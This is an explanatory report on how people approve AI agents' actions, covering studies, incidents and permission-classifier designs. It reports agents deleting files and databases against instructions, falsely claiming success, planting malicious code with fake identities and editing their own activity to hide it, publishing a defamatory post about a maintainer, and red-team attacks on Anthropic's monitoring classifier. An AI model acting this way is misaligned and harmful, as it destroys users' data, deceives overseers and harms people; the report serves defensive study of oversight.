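Bug reports describe the damage agents do, which logs of approved actions usually don't show. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files on people's computers. "YOLO", from "you only live once", is a nickname for modes that approve everything. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Most are from GitHub, and the rest are from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws.

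The researchers left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels. They could assign several causes to a report. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the software around it in 218, and user review in 105.

Zhong and colleagues divide the 105 reports into two overlapping groups. In 80, a user had switched on a mode that let actions run without asking. In 31, the approval was uninformative, meaning that the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the files. In one example, a user asked Codex to change a word in a file outside the project. The prompt displayed a dense one-line script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. The script changed only one word, and that change would have been much easier to show. A short command to run a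 setup script can be just as opaque, like `npm test` in the earlier example.

Neither group fits the usual description of approval fatigue, in which a tired person approves a clearly dangerous request. With automatic approval nobody was asked, and with uninformative approval even an alert reader might have said yes. The classification has no category for clear prompts that people approved carelessly. Such cases may be rare, but people may also be reluctant to file a public bug report about what they see as their own mistake.

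Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to always allow actions. This explanation is reasonable, and they cite research on decision fatigue to support it, but the reports can't establish it. A report may show that a user had turned prompts off but not why, and no report gives the number of prompts the user had answered before that. The researchers also built a file system designed to show people the effects of an agent's actions, so they had an interest in finding that missing information was a problem.

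Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a flaw with no demonstrated impact. The 36% that involve user review are a share of reported problems, not of all the actions people approved.

The reports are more useful for showing how such accidents happen. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. This was sensible for that task, but the protection stayed off for the next one, and the agent deleted 90% of the project. In another report, an agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file, so a user who relied on its summary would not have known the file was gone. Among reports that showed whether the damage could be undone, it was permanent in 40%.

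### Why developers click through

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners why they approve agents' actions. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, half of them in Sweden and most of the others in Brazil, China and the Netherlands. The interviews usually lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers then turned common answers into a survey, which 115 people completed, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. They recruited participants through professional contacts, social media and Reddit.

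Interviewees gave three main reasons for approving requests without much thought. One was familiarity. One participant worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. Another reason was the number of requests. As one interviewee put it, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". The third was time pressure, and one participant admitted to doing this when rushing to deliver something. Others paid less attention because the agent worked in a sandbox.

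These reasons would call for different remedies. Removing repetitive prompts should help with familiarity and volume, but a developer who has to deliver in three hours may not read even the one prompt that matters. Familiarity is also hard to separate from justified trust. Nearly a third of survey respondents said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, which may be reasonable.

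About 48% of the 107 respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default (they could pick more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. But on another question about attention to permissions, 70% said they paid close attention and only 25% said their attention was limited or had declined. The same people described themselves differently depending on the options they were given, so these percentages, like the self-reports in HAT-Lab, are a weak guide to how often anyone reads a prompt.

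One interviewee described a problem that would not show up in logs or surveys. While debugging with Codex, they refused several of its requests, and after a while the agent stopped asking but carried on working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found a legitimate alternative or had used another route to do what they had refused. Salerno and colleagues suggest that products let people rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

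*From Delegation to Action Approval* has a larger sample and more statistical analysis. The researchers recruited developers through LinkedIn and the paid survey platform Prolific in August and September 2026. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, implausibly fast answers and other suspicious ones, including one that began "A strong survey response would be:".

Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figures for individual types were lower, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Some of those approvals were probably sensible, as the researchers acknowledge. Among developers who carefully reviewed code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference was not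 reliable.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often approved something this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of no such problem. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven action types. Knowing about problems probably doesn't make people careless. More likely, people who rely heavily on agents both hear about more problems and approve more, in ways the adjustment didn't capture. One of Salerno's interviewees, by contrast, reported becoming more cautious after reading "horror stories".

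Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but careful people may both inspect diffs and review requests closely. For future work, the researchers hypothesize that prompts previewing an action's effects would lead to closer review and better decisions. They also hypothesize that developers who watch the agent and interrupt it review its requests less closely, which would fit Anthropic's figures on experienced users.

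The researchers also list approval fatigue, proposing that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, but their survey didn't test this. They asked about habits over a typical month and didn't ask about allowlists, so someone who saw few prompts and someone who saw hundreds could give the same answer. Salerno's interviewees describe the decline convincingly from their own experience, but a test would need a count of the prompts each person saw and some measure of the attention they gave to each one.

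## Incidents in which approvers were flooded or pressured

Logs and surveys cover thousands of decisions but give little detail about any single one. A few public incidents are documented well enough to show who had to decide, what they received and what they did. In two of them, people got more requests than they could handle. In two others, someone tried to pressure a person into accepting code. In another, a user got a false account of what his agent had done.

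### Flooding at Uber and curl

The best-known case of approval flooding, the September 2022 breach of the ride-hailing company Uber, involved no AI. The attacker had a contractor's password, probably bought from criminals after malware infected the contractor's own device, according to Uber's *Security update* (2022). Logging in also required the contractor's approval, so each attempt sent the contractor a request. This kept the attacker out at first, but after repeated attempts the contractor accepted one.

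From there the attacker got into several other employees' accounts and gained wider access to tools such as Slack. They downloaded some internal messages and viewed or took information from a tool for managing invoices. Uber was still investigating but had found no sign that the attacker had reached the systems behind its apps or changed its code.

Uber doesn't say how many requests there were or why the contractor gave in. HALOCK's *Uber is taken for a ride by a hacker again* (2022), a security vendor's blog post, reports that the attacker claimed to have got a password by texting an employee while posing as corporate IT. Uber gives a different origin for the password and doesn't mention such a message. Repeated requests alone may have worn the contractor down, or the attacker may also have used persuasion that Uber left out.

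In OWASP's invented expense system, thousands of harmless requests hide a few fraudulent ones, but every login request in the Uber flood was part of the attack, so the rarity of danger can't explain the contractor's mistake. A person who isn't trying to log in can reject such a request without studying it, though they may take it for a glitch. If the contractor had a 2% chance of accepting any given request (an invented figure), 50 requests would get the attacker in about 64% of the time, even if the contractor never tired. Accepting also looks like a way to make the requests stop, which is one reason many login systems now make people type in a number from the login screen. An agent in Claude Code can't repeat a request so easily, because a plain no ends its turn.

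The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, have been dealing with a flood of vulnerability reports, most of them from people who seem to mean no harm. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, estimates that curl runs in up to 30 billion places. A security team of seven decides whether each reported vulnerability is real. AI has written or helped to write many of these reports, though the team isn't approving an agent's tool calls.

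The project used to pay a bounty of $500 to $10,000 for each real vulnerability. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg described the reports this attracted. One from May 2025 looked credible and included output from a debugging tool, but the supposedly faulty function didn't exist and the debugging session was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted "far too much time" on it. He estimated that the share of reports describing a real security flaw had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

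While the bounty was still running, Stenberg wrote that each report took three or four team members between half an hour and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or roughly 30 to 360 hours for every real flaw. The team tried making reporters declare AI use, banning people and publicly shaming them. Reporters stopped admitting to AI use after three or four reports, and a banned person could open a new account the next day.

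In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. Some described ordinary bugs, but none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). Stenberg announced that he was ending the bounty to remove the incentive to send in badly researched reports. It closed on 1 February.

The flood of reports continued, but their quality improved. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) dates the improvement to March, when curl returned to the reporting platform HackerOne after a period on GitHub. By May the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. How much the end of the bounty contributed to the better quality is unclear, because the project changed platforms and AI tools improved at around the same time.

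Higher-quality AI vulnerability reports take longer to review, according to Stenberg's October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), which put the time at hours to days per issue. A reviewer can reject a fabricated report at the first false claim but has to check a plausible one to the end. The slides describe AI as great at finding bugs but weak at judging whether a bug threatens anyone's security, which leaves that judgement to the team. The team also receives duplicate reports because several people run the same tools.

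About ten reports a day came in over a weekend in October and the days after it, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026). At the earlier estimate of 1.5 to 12 hours per report, that is 2 to 17 hours of reviewing a day for each of the seven members.

The curl team responded by closing its inbox on 1 July for a planned five weeks, according to Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026). Since 26 October it has insisted that people report minor vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that over 90% of submissions in recent years were quickly recognisable as less than high severity. The team also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time. Even so, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), a single email on 5 November listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of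 them rated low, and came from a scanning service run by Anthropic that curl had signed up for.

These accounts describe how much work careful review takes, and a team that chose to accept fewer requests instead of skimming them. None of them shows a tired reviewer making a wrong decision. A developer who is tired of an agent's prompts can also reduce them by turning them off, but then tool calls run without review, whereas an unread report leaves a possible flaw in place.

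### Pressure on two maintainers

A single request can be hard to refuse if its sender won't take no for an answer. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, closed a proposed code change from an account called MJ Rathbun. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires new code to have a human in the loop who can show that they understand the change, so closing the request was routine.

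The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh, as Willison noted at the time. The post, about 1,100 words long, accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". It used his contribution record and personal information from the web, and presented made-up details as fact. Shambaugh did not give way. He answered on the project's page that the closure followed its policy and that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct. He also published his own account. The agent later posted an apology and kept sending code to other projects.

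Because the pressure came after the decision, it could work only by getting Shambaugh to reverse it or by making maintainers more hesitant the next time. It did persuade some bystanders. Shambaugh estimates, without an actual count, that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its post. He plausibly explains this by noting that checking every claim in such a post takes far more work than reading it. The maze experiments also found that people check more when checking is easy.

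Shambaugh closed the request under a general rule, so he didn't have to win an argument about the code. The maintainers later concluded that the speed-up was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have merged it anyway. Such a rule will sometimes turn away good work, but it also prevents a persuasive case for one change from affecting the decision.

The agent's operator also had a chance to stop the post. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, and Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces part of the statement. When the agent mentioned a comment on one of its code changes, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

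The operator had an obvious reason to play down their own part. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* points out that the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared, and the operator didn't explain why. The agent's personality file, which the operator also published, included the instruction "Don't stand down" and described the agent as a scientific programming god. Shambaugh believes the claim that the post was unplanned. According to Shambaugh, the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. This suggests that the agent was running unattended, but the operator could still have told it earlier to retaliate against anyone who rejected its work.

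In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, recorded a more deceptive attempt. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of an exercise in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network but also had access to the real internet. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the exercise, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

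In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities, which it used to pressure a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also sent messages and files directly to people, and a member of the public who suspected that the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

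Inventing supporters is a clever way to pressure an approver because people usually, and sensibly, treat agreement among several others as evidence. Here one agent was the source of every supporting opinion, so additional supporters would not have added evidence.

AISI's setup for the exercise made this more likely. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, left internet access open and given no instruction against deceiving people. In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the agent believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, it is unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. That matters a great deal for judging the model, but much less for judging the maintainer's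 position, because the messages would have looked the same either way.

AISI could reconstruct the agent's side from transcripts of the runs, but it reports much less about the maintainer, such as what first looked suspicious or how long the pressure lasted. AISI credits human judgement and ordinary good practice for stopping the worst outcomes, but says the margin was narrow in several cases because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

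### A false account at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported on social media, with screenshots of the agent's messages, that it had deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

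Lemkin never approved the deletion. His instruction to change nothing was only text in a conversation, and the software ran the command without requiring his approval. The initial failure was therefore in permissions rather than human judgement. The agent's false statement mattered later, when Lemkin had to decide whether to attempt a recovery. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still there.

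The agent may have generated its answer without checking whether a rollback was available. Lemkin could test the claim by trying one. OWASP's account of the incident also mentions false test results, which are harder to detect because developers normally use tests to check an agent's work.

### Why the maintainers could refuse

Shambaugh has said he could withstand the attack because he had worked out that its author was an agent and had experimented with coding agents. He had also removed his personal information from data brokers and thought carefully about what he posted under his own name. He had "the time, expertise, and wherewithal" to spend hours on a reply that day. He thinks the next thousand targets won't be as well prepared.

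AISI's maintainer presumably had expertise too, but how much time they had is unknown. Code stays out of a project until a maintainer merges it, so neither maintainer had to accept the change, and neither needed it. In the terms of the worked model, a false alarm lost them very little, so it made sense to refuse on fairly slight suspicion. A developer whose own agent asks to run a command is in a much weaker position, because every refusal delays work the developer wants done. The request also comes from a tool that may have behaved well all day, whereas the maintainers were dealing with strangers.

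Being free to refuse isn't enough to protect an approver, though. The Uber contractor didn't have to accept the login requests either, and refusing them led only to more interruptions. Part of the difference may be that refusing one request at Uber didn't prevent the next. The maintainers also had material to read, no time limit, and a discussion that others could see and join, while the contractor had to respond to a bare request, probably alone.

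The curl team has plenty of expertise but much less freedom to refuse. Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) acknowledges that no law forces the team to fix flaws, but argues that ignoring real vulnerabilities would betray curl's users. Some members also sell support that includes secure releases, so they have a contractual duty to those customers. The team can therefore turn down a new feature without much thought but has to investigate a security report, which makes a report the better way for an attacker to get a maintainer's attention.

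### Cases that never become public

These incidents provide almost no evidence of how often approvers give way. Only AISI's has a known total number of runs, and its rate of ten in 122 doesn't carry over to ordinary use, where developers leave their filters on. The 19 actions in that test also weren't independent, because most came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

How incidents come to light also affects which ones are known. Shambaugh and Lemkin published what had happened to them. AISI began investigating because its security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. At Uber the attacker posted a message to a company-wide Slack channel, though Uber credits its own monitoring with spotting the problem quickly. A quieter intruder might have stayed longer, and a maintainer who merges malicious code after a friendly conversation has no reason to publish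 an account of it. Open-source projects are probably overrepresented as well because, unlike most companies, they argue in public.

None of the five people or teams approved a harmful action because an agent's own prompts had worn them down, which is the failure one would expect from approval fatigue. The Uber case comes closest, but a human attacker triggered those requests. As with the public bug reports, such approvals may be rare or unreported. A developer who approves the 80th prompt of the afternoon and loses a folder may never realize that the approval caused the loss.

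## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

Someone who relies on an agent all day needs to keep receiving the requests that matter, so they can't cut their workload by closing the inbox, as the curl team did. The usual answer is risk-tiered confirmation, in which software forbids some actions, lets low-risk ones run, and sends the rest to a person for review. Huang and Zhou (2026) call this an "Approval Gate" in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. Their version has a fixed order, in which the software first blocks anything that matches a deny rule, then runs anything that matches an allow rule, and leaves the remaining decisions to a person.

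As in Claude Code, a rule that bans an action overrides any rule that allows it. Actions that no rule covers need a person's approval, so an action nobody foresaw triggers a prompt instead of running. But each new tool the agent gets adds to the actions that need approval, until someone decides which of that tool's actions to allow or ban.

The software has to enforce the tiers, because an agent may not follow an instruction to ask for approval. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

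### Sorting actions by what they do

Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Anthropic's permission classifier uses two other properties that matter for agents, the action's destination and whether the user asked for it. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the user is working in, so sending a file anywhere else counts as a possible leak. It treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order, and anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent setting up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the attempt because the role went far beyond the request.

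The form of an action is a poor guide to its risk. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a mouse click is a very basic action but can confirm a destructive operation.

Suppose an office agent can use its user's email, calendar, files and payment system. The user asks it to set up Thursday's meeting with a supplier, send the agenda, pay the supplier's March invoice and tidy the meeting notes. The table gives one reasonable way to sort ten actions the agent might propose.

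| Action | Can someone undo it? | Possible damage | Destination | Did the user ask? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox for the supplier's emails | Nothing to undo | Low | Inside | Implied | Allow |
| Add the meeting to the user's calendar | Yes | Low | Inside | Yes | Allow |
| Move duplicate notes to the trash | Yes, for a while | Low | Inside | Yes | Allow |
| Email the agenda to the supplier's usual address | No | Low | Known outsider | Yes | Allow |
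| Attach another supplier's contract to that email | No | High | Known outsider | No | Review |
| Permanently delete a notes folder that colleagues share | No | Medium | Inside, but affects others | Unclear | Review |
| Pay the $4,800 invoice to the account on file | With difficulty | $4,800 | Known outsider | Yes | Review |
| Pay it to a new account given in an email | With difficulty | $4,800 | Unknown | Not to that account | Review, with extra checks |
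| Switch off the log of the agent's own actions | Yes, but the gap remains | High | Inside | No | Forbid |
| Forward all incoming mail to an outside address | Not for mail already sent | High | Unknown | No | Forbid |

A single rule for the email tool would put some of these actions in the wrong tier, since the agenda, the contract and the forwarding all involve sending mail but belong in three different tiers. As the two deletions show, the easiest way to take an action out of the middle tier is often to make it reversible. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside the project without a classifier check because developers can review and undo the edits through version control. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

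### When a prompt is worth its cost

The middle of the table is the hard part, and the worked model helps. A prompt lowers an action's expected loss from p × L to p × (1 − c) × L, where p is the chance that the action is dangerous, c the catch rate and L the possible loss. The prompt is therefore worth showing when

p × c × L > cost of interrupting

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did. An approval prompt is then worth up to $6.80 if the possible loss is $50,000, and up to $0.68 if it is $5,000.

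Even short interruptions cost money. In Yan's experiment, people who had written their own rules spent about nine seconds on each prompt, or 15 cents for someone whose time is worth $60 an hour. If the reviewer also refuses 3% of safe requests and each needless refusal wastes 12 minutes, that adds 36 cents on average. At a total of 51 cents, a prompt is clearly worthwhile for the $50,000 action but only just worthwhile for the $5,000 one. A developer who loses their train of thought loses more than nine seconds, which could make the prompt for the $5,000 action cost more than it saves.

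The two invoice payments show how much p matters. For the account on file, a prompt is worth about 65 cents, so some companies would reasonably let such payments run without one. If 1 in 20 requests to use a new account were fraudulent (an invented figure), a prompt for a payment of the same size would be worth about $33.

The calculation also shows when a prompt isn't enough. For the $50,000 action, the prompt reduces the expected loss by $6.80, to $43.20. If the action is worth less than $43.20 to the user, the software should forbid it or someone should find a way to make it reversible.

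The rule treats c as fixed, but c falls as the reviewer gets more requests. The reviewer in the worked model catches 95% of dangers at 40 requests an hour and 39% at 240. Suppose 40 requests an hour could each cause a $50,000 loss and another 200 could each cause a $500 loss, with 1 in 1,000 dangerous in both groups. Reviewing only the first 40 prevents about $1,900 of expected loss an hour. Reviewing all 240 prevents about $790 from the first group and $39 from the second. The 200 extra prompts therefore make the user more than $1,000 an hour worse off, even though reviewing each one at the 95% catch rate would prevent about 47 cents of expected loss.

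So it's safer to start with the number of prompts a person can read properly and use them for the actions with the largest p × L. That number will vary. In Turan's simulation, the best share of actions to review rose from 64% to 72% when the reviewer could handle 50 reviews before tiring instead of 25. Without fatigue in the calculation, the best policy was to ask about almost everything.

### A classifier in the middle tier

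A permission classifier can take over most of the middle tier, so that a person reviews only the actions it can't decide on. In Anthropic's design, read-only tools, edits inside the project and actions that match a narrow allow rule run without review. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and delegation to other agents.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Tool results are the main way hostile text gets into a session. If a planted file contains an instruction to post a password file to a website, the classifier doesn't receive the instruction but does receive the attempt to post the file, which the user didn't request. The drawback is that when the agent tries to cancel a numbered job the user never mentioned, the classifier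 can't determine whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up. When Anthropic tried other combinations, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, and removing the user's messages made it block things the user had plainly requested.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage gives a yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about only those actions that the first one flagged. Anthropic published these rates:

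| | Safe actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through roughly another tenth of the overeager actions. A company could instead send everything the first stage flags to a person. That person would get about 850 needless prompts in every 10,000 safe tool calls, compared with 40 needless blocks when the second stage is used. If the person caught 90% of the flagged dangers, the system would catch about 84% of all dangers, almost exactly the same as with the second stage. At the testers' 13.6% catch rate, it would catch about 13%. A person would probably do better than the testers, because dangers would be more common among flagged actions,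 but would have to do much better to justify the extra prompts.

The 17% is uncertain because it is based on 52 cases. If nine of them got through, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history, and approving one action doesn't mean approving the next similar one. Changes to the classifier's instructions haven't fixed this without doing more harm than good.

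When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry. After repeated blocks, the software asks the user, or ends the process if the agent is running unattended.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the firm's attack on the classifier as a pilot, meant partly to work out how to run such tests. Over two weeks, the firm inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo shared and a separate set it kept back. The second set is the better test, and on it the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed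 and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising examples. The attacks were deliberately harder and more malicious than ordinary agent mistakes, so the 7% doesn't show how often the classifier fails in normal use.

A second outside test gives little evidence about how well the classifier works. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the models were resisting nearly all the attacks by themselves. In August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger claims works 80% of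 the time.

Classifiers have quickly become standard. According to Anthropic, auto mode began as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. It became the default for new sessions on the main paid plans on 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. This extends auto mode well beyond coding, but Anthropic's safety figures cover only Claude Code. A shell command has a fairly definite effect that a classifier can assess, but whether an email is appropriate may depend on a relationship the classifier has no information about.

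### How Codex and other products divide the work

OpenAI's Codex asks for approval mainly when an action would leave its sandbox. In Auto-review mode, a second agent answers those requests instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions in this mode stop for a person about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without the reviewer | Read-only tools, narrow allow rules, edits in the project | Whatever the sandbox permits |
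| What the reviewer receives | User's messages and tool calls | User's messages, agent's visible updates, tool calls and results |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Other attacks missed | 5.7% of synthetic data leaks | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |
| False alarms | 0.4% of real tool calls | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved |

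The rows aren't directly comparable, because the companies used different test cases and the false alarm rates have different denominators. Among all Codex actions, including those that stayed in the sandbox, the reviewer refused about 0.07%. Some of the 0.9% may not be false alarms, since tired users approve bad requests too. The 0.7% leaves out destructive deletions and data tampering. With those included, the reviewer missed 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues add that most of these misses weren't serious and that researchers often agreed with the decision to allow them.

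The designs differ most in what the reviewer receives. OpenAI's reviewer gets the agent's visible messages and the tool results, and can look up missing facts. That could help it tell whether a job identified by number belongs to the user, but it also exposes the reviewer to the agent's own account of events and to hostile text. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, 5.8% of attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review, compared with 19% when the model had full access. The reviewer therefore seems to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, though Anthropic is a competitor and OpenAI has since released a new version.

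When a Codex user disagrees with a refusal, they can approve one retry of that action, though the automated reviewer can still refuse it. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to change the boundary, for example by adding a scratch folder to the sandbox, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve noisy requests. This advice is also sound when the reviewer is a person.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 had approval prompts, and 14 let users write policies. None relied on a model to judge whether an action matched what the user wanted, which Wang and colleagues took as strong evidence that companies had found human participation more reliable. Four months later, such a model was the default reviewer in Claude Code.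 These models don't solve another problem the survey identified. Each "always allow" click widens what an agent may do, and none of the 21 products had a principled way to narrow it again.

### Letting users write the rules

If people are poor at judging requests one at a time, they might do better by deciding in advance, when nobody is waiting. Yan's August 2026 experiment with a simulated day, described earlier, also tested this. Of the 121 people who finished, 113 met the study's criteria, and 35 of these set rules before the day began for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it.

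| | Approved every action | Approved what a model picked | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection, though only their gap with the first group remained statistically significant after correction. People in all three groups completed most of the necessary actions and felt in control.

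Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules left the decision to a later prompt. They chose "go ahead" for 10 and "never" for 16. The "never" rules automatically blocked 31 overreaching actions, and the "go ahead" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved two-thirds of them. Private information was the clearest missed opportunity. Both of the private-information actions were overreach, so "never" would have been the right rule, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants couldn't have known that in advance, and a person who might one day want help with their bank records has a sensible reason not to choose "never".

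It's harder to explain why people who had written rules said yes so often. They approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Part of the gap could arise because people who chose "never" didn't get those prompts, while more permissive people did. That can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all 245 overreaching actions went ahead, whatever the rule. Perhaps people felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, but we can't tell from Yan's data. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, though the result was similar among the 16 who were randomly assigned.

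Whether the rules save effort is less clear. Each rule writer spent about 98 seconds in total on prompts and roughly 31 seconds setting the rules. Over one simulated day, the saving was too small to be reliable. A second day under the same rules would save about 45 seconds compared with approving everything, and more if people replaced some "ask first" rules with firm ones. Yan suggests that software could help by proposing narrower rules from experience, such as allowing messages to someone the user has repeatedly approved while still asking about new recipients. That might work well for messages, but for riskier actions it would give permanent permission for things the user had habitually approved without reading.

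### Approving a plan instead of each step

Another way to reduce the number of decisions is to ask people to approve whole plans instead of single actions. Users seem to read plans more closely than single prompts, and the rule for when to ask also favours plans. If an agent will take 30 actions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, there is about a 3% chance that at least one is dangerous. With a possible loss of $5,000 and a 13.6% catch rate, one prompt for the whole plan is worth up to about $20, or 20 minutes of a $60-an-hour reviewer's time, while a prompt for a single action is worth up to 68 cents.

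A person who reviews an agent's plan in advance can catch only the dangers that are in the plan. Wang and colleagues argue that no advance authorisation can be complete, because new subgoals come up during the work, circumstances change and the agent has to replan. Chen and colleagues give the example of permission prompts that appear only after the agent has formed its plan. If an attacker has put an instruction on a web page that the agent opens in step 12, that instruction isn't in the plan, so the reviewer can't catch it however carefully they read.

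Plan approval therefore works well for catching misunderstandings, such as when an agent intends to delete branches on the shared server but the user meant the local copies. It works much less well against prompt injection. If the plan is a few paragraphs of prose and the software doesn't enforce it, the agent can still take actions the user didn't approve. A plan would be more useful if it set limits that software can check, such as 14 named files, two named recipients and a maximum of $200, because the software could then stop any action outside those limits and ask for a new decision. Such a plan takes more work to write, and nobody may know the limits at the start of an exploratory task.

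### Actions in the wrong tier

All these schemes assume that someone can sort actions correctly, but people disagree about how to sort them. The three reviewers that Turan simulated with an AI model scored only 0.52 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their majority label matched Turan's own 74% of the time. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this.

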